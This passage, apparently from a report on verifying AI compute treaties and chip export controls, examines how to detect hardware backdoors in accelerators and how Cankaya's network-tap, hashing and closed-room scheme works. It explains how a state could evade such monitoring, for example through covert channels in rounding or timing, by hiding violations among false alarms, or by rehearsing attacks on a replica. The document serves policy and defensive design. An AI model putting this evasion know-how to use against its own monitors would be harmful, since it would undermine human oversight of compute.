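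Dorschel and colleagues' improved comparison method found every change that Puschner and colleagues had made, with fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. Designers can identify the lookalike cells and avoid them, with little loss of speed or increase in chip area. Better microscopes might also distinguish some of the pairs, though Dorschel and colleagues expect that using the most sensitive methods across a whole chip would be expensive.

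No public study seems to have repeated such a test on an accelerator as advanced as the H20, which is made with a process several generations newer than 28 nanometres. Given the trend towards smaller features, there is little reason to expect better results on such a chip.

### The true design and a random sample

China could use this method on imported accelerators by picking chips at random from ordinary deliveries and having a laboratory take them apart, much as treaty inspectors might. It would also need the true design file. Nvidia could commit to one by publishing a digital fingerprint of it, so that it could not later substitute another file. The comparison can reveal only changes made after the design was complete. Dorschel and colleagues, like Puschner's team, assume that the design can be trusted and that the danger comes from the factory or from someone who intercepted the files.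 This suits a company that sends its own design to a foreign factory, but China mainly suspects the designer. If Nvidia had put a backdoor in the design, every chip would match the file, so experts would also have to study the design itself for hidden functions.

The number of chips inspectors would need to examine depends on who might be a target. A backdoor in the standard design would be in every chip, so one or two would be enough. But a government might alter only the chips going to a few sensitive customers. If it had altered 300 of the 300,000 H20s that Nvidia reportedly ordered, inspectors would need to destroy about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding an altered one in the sample. At roughly $12,000 each, that would cost $36 million, or 1% of the order, before any laboratory work. Scanning chips without destroying them would avoid this loss, but current methods either need a particle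 accelerator as a light source or produce less sharp images.

### Who benefits from secrecy

Even if Nvidia were willing to hand over its design, it might need permission from the US government, which would have reasons to refuse. The design would help Chinese companies build competing accelerators. It would also show a state laboratory where the security circuits are and how they work.

The certification scale for smartcards gives a rough idea of how much it helps to keep a chip's design secret. In the earlier example of a state laboratory, stolen design documents contributed 6 of the attack's 43 points. If the documents were public, the attack would still score 37, well above the threshold for the highest rating. Secrecy is therefore a fairly weak defence against a government that can steal documents or photograph the circuits of chips it already owns. It is more useful against a smuggler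 who has no spies and no such laboratory.

Export enforcement and treaty verification therefore favour different chip security designs. For export enforcement, the manufacturer can keep the details secret, because smugglers don't have to agree to the design. Under a treaty, however, the inspected state must accept the device, and a government that suspects a backdoor has little reason to accept a device it cannot examine.

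A secure reading room like the Banbury centre might be a compromise, since vetted experts could study a design without publishing it. But the parties would have to decide what happens when they find a flaw. The Banbury centre normally told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. In rare cases, including one in 2019, it delayed giving Huawei full details so that Britain could protect its networks first. Chinese inspectors who found a flaw in Nvidia's chips could keep it secret for much longer, and use it to falsify treaty reports or attack American data centres that run the same chips. The United States could demand immediate disclosure, but would have no reliable way to tell whether China had complied.

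A small separate device with a published design, such as FlexHEG's guarantee processor, would ease this conflict because the accelerator's own design could stay secret. But China would still not know whether the H20 has a backdoor.

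## Verification without chips that both sides trust

If China cannot tell whether an H20 has a backdoor, a treaty could avoid relying on anything the H20 reports. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a way to do this. Naci Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, published it in June 2026 as a working draft so that experts could point out its mistakes.

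Cankaya assumes the hardest case, in which two rival states have the most advanced hacking abilities in the world and each colludes with all its domestic companies. The inspected state wants to break the agreement secretly, and the inspecting party wants to steal the inspected state's models and data. Cankaya recommends that researchers give very low priority to making accelerators that two such states could both trust. New accelerators take years to develop, and decades of work on nuclear treaty equipment have produced only extremely simple electronics that both sides trust. Cankaya wants an alternative that fits existing data centres, takes weeks or months to deploy, and costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%.

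### Recording one request

The design relies on hashes, digital fingerprints like the ones chips sign in attestation. A hash is often 256 bits long, however much data it covers, and nobody can feasibly recover the data from it. Once the inspecting party holds a hash, the inspected state cannot substitute different data.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot a question, and a group of a few hundred accelerators computes the answer. The group's only connection to the outside world is a monitored cable.

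1. The question comes in through the cable, and the answer goes out the same way.
2. A network tap belonging to the inspecting party copies everything that passes. The simplest way to copy the traffic is with a passive splitter, which divides the light in one optical fibre between two.
3. The tap computes a hash of each batch of traffic, without knowing where one answer ends and the next begins.
4. It sends the hashes out on a fibre. Another splitter gives the inspected state a copy, so that it can compute the same hashes and check that the tap has sent nothing else.
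5. Both sides store the hashes and note when they arrived. The tap doesn't send the time itself, because it could hide a message in the last digits. The inspected state also keeps the traffic and a list of what each part of it was.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) works out this recording stage in detail. Each batch must be large enough that the inspecting party can't guess its contents from its hash. AI models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If each batch contained one token, the inspecting party could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in a model's vocabulary and see which hashes matched. A batch of 100 network packets would prevent this.

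They also estimate the storage needed to record the traffic of 100,000 accelerators that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. In the least efficient format, the inspected state would have to keep about 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

### Re-examining a sample

The inspecting party can later ask for the data behind any hash. The data is examined in a closed room inside the inspected state's facility, so it never leaves the building.

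1. The inspecting party picks hashes at random and sends its choice into the room through a link that carries data in only one direction.
2. The inspected state supplies the matching traffic, including the user's question and the answer. It also supplies details of the model, software and hardware that produced the answer.
3. Three separate sets of computers receive the data. Each side trusts one set, and a third party trusts the other.
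4. Each set checks that the traffic matches the hash, then runs the declared model on the question to see whether it produces the same answer.
5. Each set also checks the treaty's rules, such as whether the model is on an approved list.
6. If the sets agree, a short result leaves the room and both sides receive a copy.

If the inspected state cannot produce data that matches the hash, it fails the check. If the model produces a different output, the state may have made a false declaration or there may have been a technical fault. If the sets of computers disagree, no result leaves the room and the parties investigate.

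The sampling formula for inspections gives 3,200 checks a 96% chance of exposing a state that misreports 0.1% of its records, however much traffic there is. But a state could commit a serious violation by sending out one secret model of a terabyte, which would make up only about 0.03% of a day's traffic from the 100,000 accelerators. Inspectors would need about 10,000 checks of that day's records for a 95% chance of catching it. Cankaya expects computers to screen millions of tasks a day, which would be more than enough if the checks were reliable.

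### How each side checks the other's devices

| Part | Who relies on it | What the other side fears | How the other side checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network tap | Inspecting party | It sends out secrets | The inspected state gets a copy of the hashes and recomputes them |
| Transmitter that forwards the hashes | Inspected state | It changes or drops hashes | The inspecting party's tap gets a copy of what was forwarded |
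| Computers in the closed room | One set for each side and a third party | Another set lies or leaks data | No result leaves unless all sets agree |
| Splitters and one-way links | Both sides | Hidden electronics | Both can examine the parts |

The inspected state needs its own transmitter because the tap could hide a message in the timing or colour of its light. The transmitter converts the signal to electricity and back to light, and sends it at times that the tap does not control. This removes any hidden message but lets the inspected state alter the hashes, so a splitter sends the forwarded signal back to the tap for comparison.

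Traffic between the accelerators and their users could also carry hidden messages, for example in the arbitrary numbers that label each network connection. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues would replace these with random numbers that neither side controls. A device from each side commits to a number before the other's is revealed, and the system combines the two into a result that is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random.

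Only the splitters, one-way links and physical barriers have to be open to both sides. A basic splitter is made of fibres with their glass cores fused together. Inspectors can examine it under a microscope, and it has no processor that could hide a backdoor. If they are still suspicious, they can replace it and take the original to a laboratory.

The closed room still needs fast hardware to rerun AI models, and may have to use accelerators that nobody trusts. Cankaya proposes that a small trusted device send such an accelerator the question, but not the answer that the inspected state declared, and then compare the two answers. An accelerator with a backdoor could still give a wrong answer, but it would not have the declared answer to copy.

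### What guards and inspectors still have to protect

Cankaya calls physical security a prerequisite, and doubts that anyone will soon make hardware that a highly capable state cannot tamper with unless someone is watching it. Cameras, sensors or guards would therefore continuously monitor:

- who enters the data centre, and which devices they touch
- the cables of the taps and sensors
- unusual radio signals or sound from the servers
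- the outside of the building.

Inspectors would occasionally examine a random sample of the optical parts, sensors and any seals. They would also check who made each tap and computer, because each side trusts only processors made in its own country.

The accelerators themselves would need no tamper protection. The inspected state's technicians could open and repair them, as long as they did not add a transmitter or a second cable, or leave with a storage drive. The table compares this approach with one that requires trusting every chip, for 100,000 accelerators in groups of 256.

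| | Trusting every accelerator | Cankaya's design |
|---|---|---|
| Devices that must resist tampering | 100,000 accelerators | About 400 taps and their transmitters, and the closed room |
| Complexity | About 80 billion transistors in an H100 | Simple hashing circuits and glass, but more complex computers in the closed room |
| Who must trust them | Both sides | One side, except for the optical parts |
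| Chips freed by one undetected failure | One, or every chip of that design if the attack is reusable | A group of 256, or more if the failure is in the building's boundary |
| Surroundings | Less important if the chips protect themselves | Every door, cable and power line matters |

The design leaves far fewer devices to protect, but it makes verification depend much more on the building. One overlooked fibre could let a whole group of accelerators be used in secret without anyone tampering with a chip.

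Taps at the data centre's outer boundary would be even fewer and cheaper. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that they would cost less than 0.01% of what the data centre costs. But they would not record the traffic between accelerators inside the data centre. Taps on that traffic would cost about 0.2–1.5% of what the data centre costs, and could probably record only random samples because the accelerators exchange so much data.

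### Power meters and the other layers

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. One uses security features built into AI chips, and two use devices outside the chips, namely network taps and analogue sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, including whistleblowers, staff interviewed by inspectors and national intelligence agencies. They think any full layer could verify compliance on its own, and that combining layers would make up for weaknesses in each.

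Cankaya's design is mainly a version of the network-tap layer. Baker and colleagues describe taps that both sides have vetted, whereas Cankaya lets each side rely on its own devices. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also suggest special-purpose monitoring hardware and a data centre that both sides have verified. They think such a scheme could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort, while Cankaya estimates weeks or months.

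Power meters would help inspectors find computing work that a state had not declared. Inspectors could calculate how much electricity the declared work should use and look for an excess. But the energy that a calculation uses depends on the numbers being processed, their format and the chip's voltage. If the declared work could plausibly use 100 units of energy, a state might do it with 60 and use the other 40 for secret work.

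In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this effect on Nvidia A100 accelerators. They assumed that the meter was perfect and that the declared work really took place. The figures below compare the hidden work with the most work the accelerator could do in the declared number format.

| Test or calculation | Hidden work |
|---|---|
| Most that the meter could fail to rule out | 116% |
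| Schedule designed to use as much energy as honest work | at least 41% |
| Most that inspectors could fail to rule out under the strictest extra conditions | 5.9% |

The first figure exceeds 100% because the chip works faster in some formats than in others. The strictest conditions include rerunning the declared work at a known voltage and clock speed. If the 5.9% also applied to a data centre with 100,000 accelerators, it would equal the full-time work of 5,900 accelerators, and 5,000 might be enough for a secret training run. Power meters can therefore support the taps but are a weak substitute for them.

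### Tests and prototypes in 2026

Nobody seems to have built the whole system. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues say their recording device still needs testing on real hardware. They simulated part of it in software at about 39 megabits per second. The 100,000 accelerators in their proposal would produce about 320 gigabits per second, roughly 8,000 times as much. Other researchers have built devices that remove hidden messages from network traffic at 100 gigabits per second, but assumed that one party could be trusted to run them. Taps are an established technology, and Germany's stock exchange operator uses 60 devices in Frankfurt to record trading traffic.

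Cankaya has reproduced the exact output of a small language model, Qwen3 4B, by simulating the original hardware's arithmetic. The engineering company Amodo Design is testing optical taps and a way to wipe an accelerator's memory. To verify a wipe, inspectors fill the memory with random data and then request randomly chosen parts of it. If the machine returns them correctly and quickly enough, it has no room left for a hidden model. Wiping a group of servers would take tens of minutes for their main memory and hours for their drives.

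Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the closed room. They would let the inspected state prove mathematically, without revealing a declared model, that the model produced a given answer. One existing method takes 803 seconds on an A100 to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Cankaya calculates that 100 accelerators could make about 11,000 such proofs a day, enough to detect a violation rate of 0.028% with 95% confidence. But the method does not yet reproduce an accelerator's rounding exactly.

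### Answers that must repeat exactly

Accelerators round numbers as they work, so the order of a calculation can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds that to 100. If it adds 0.4 again, it still has 100. But if it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

Small differences like this can change a model's answer. If inspectors tolerated them, a state could send hidden messages by choosing between acceptable answers. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues estimate that, with some tolerance, each token could carry about 0.1 bits. At full capacity, 200,000 accelerators could leak about 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

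Exact repetition would close this route, but the inspected state would have to record its software versions, how it divided the work between accelerators, and how many requests they processed together. Cankaya posted *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* on the forum LessWrong for criticism, and a commenter objected that one unpredictable component or software update could break exact repetition. The burden might also encourage companies to move work to unmonitored hardware. Cankaya replied that much of the software for running finished models already gives repeatable results under fixed conditions, and the commenter accepted this.

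Training is still hard to verify. Each step depends on the previous ones, so inspectors cannot easily check one step on its own, and training across several data centres would send huge amounts of data between them. Cankaya suggests verifying the use of finished models first and relying on audits of those models until inspectors can verify training. Until then, a treaty meant mainly to limit training would have a serious gap.

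*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a related design that does not require exact repetition. The inspected state must show that a permitted computation predicts a randomly chosen answer well. The better the prediction, the smaller any message hidden in the answer can be.

### Hidden sites and other ways out

Like chip inspections, the system covers only data centres that inspectors know about. A LessWrong commenter argued that both sides would at least need a trusted way to track chips. Cankaya agreed that this was very important but left it out of scope, calling the solutions more political than technological. Baker and colleagues also treat hidden data centres as a separate problem.

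A state could try to send data out of a declared building by radio, through the power lines or as sound. Cankaya recommends jamming radio signals and filtering power lines, and considers it much more realistic to keep leaks below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. But sending a page of 2,000 characters would take only 16 seconds, and that might be enough if the page contained a secret model's answer to an important military question.

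The state could also train a secret model and leave it in the data centre. Taps at the boundary would not detect this directly. Inspectors would need to check that declared work accounted for the accelerators' time, wipe the accelerators' memory, or sample the traffic between them.

The inspecting party could try to steal data too. Even a few leaked bits from the closed room might matter, because its computers handle models and customers' data. But the room may need only three racks, so it is easier to protect than the whole data centre.

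### Faults, cheating and rehearsal

A failed check, like a broken seal, may have an innocent cause. Another commenter on Cankaya's post pointed out that a state could hide its violations among false alarms. Suppose the checks wrongly flag 0.1% of honest records (an invented rate). In a sample of 3,200, inspectors would expect about three false alarms. If the state also misreported 0.1% of its records, they would expect about six flagged records. But an honest state would also produce six or more about one time in ten.

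A sample of 32,000 would make the difference clear, with about 64 alarms instead of 32. This works only if both sides know the normal rate in advance and the state cannot raise it by causing faults. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for common false alarms and agree on a procedure for investigating them, but does not specify the procedure. False alarms should be rare when computers compare hashes, and more common when an AI system must judge whether someone used a model for a forbidden purpose.

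A state could also build a replica of the system and practise until an attack worked reliably. Cankaya accepts this but replies that the attack would have to defeat every layer at once, on every attempt. The attacker would have to make a tap produce believable hashes, because the inspecting party would notice missing ones if the tap were disabled. Inspectors could also re-examine old records with newer software, so the state would have to anticipate checks that did not yet exist.

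This reply is persuasive for attacks on the taps and the closed room, but weaker for attacks that bypass them. A state that found an undetected way to get data out of the building would not need to defeat either.

### Smugglers

This design would do almost nothing to stop a smuggler, because it deliberately puts the protection in the building rather than in the chips. The servers would work normally in a Chinese data centre that no inspector had equipped, so a smuggler who could afford to spend $7,000 per chip on a bypass would not have to spend anything on one.

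At most, the tap at the original site would stop sending hashes, which would give investigators a lead, as a missed location check would. But in the Super Micro case, the buyer allegedly had nowhere to run so many servers, so there might never have been a working data centre where a tap could be installed.

Taps could be more useful in real data centres that rent out exported accelerators. Re-examining the traffic they capture could show what a remote customer is doing, which a location check cannot. The Commerce Department could make the equipment a condition of an export licence, but it would also need permission from the owner and the host government to guard the building.
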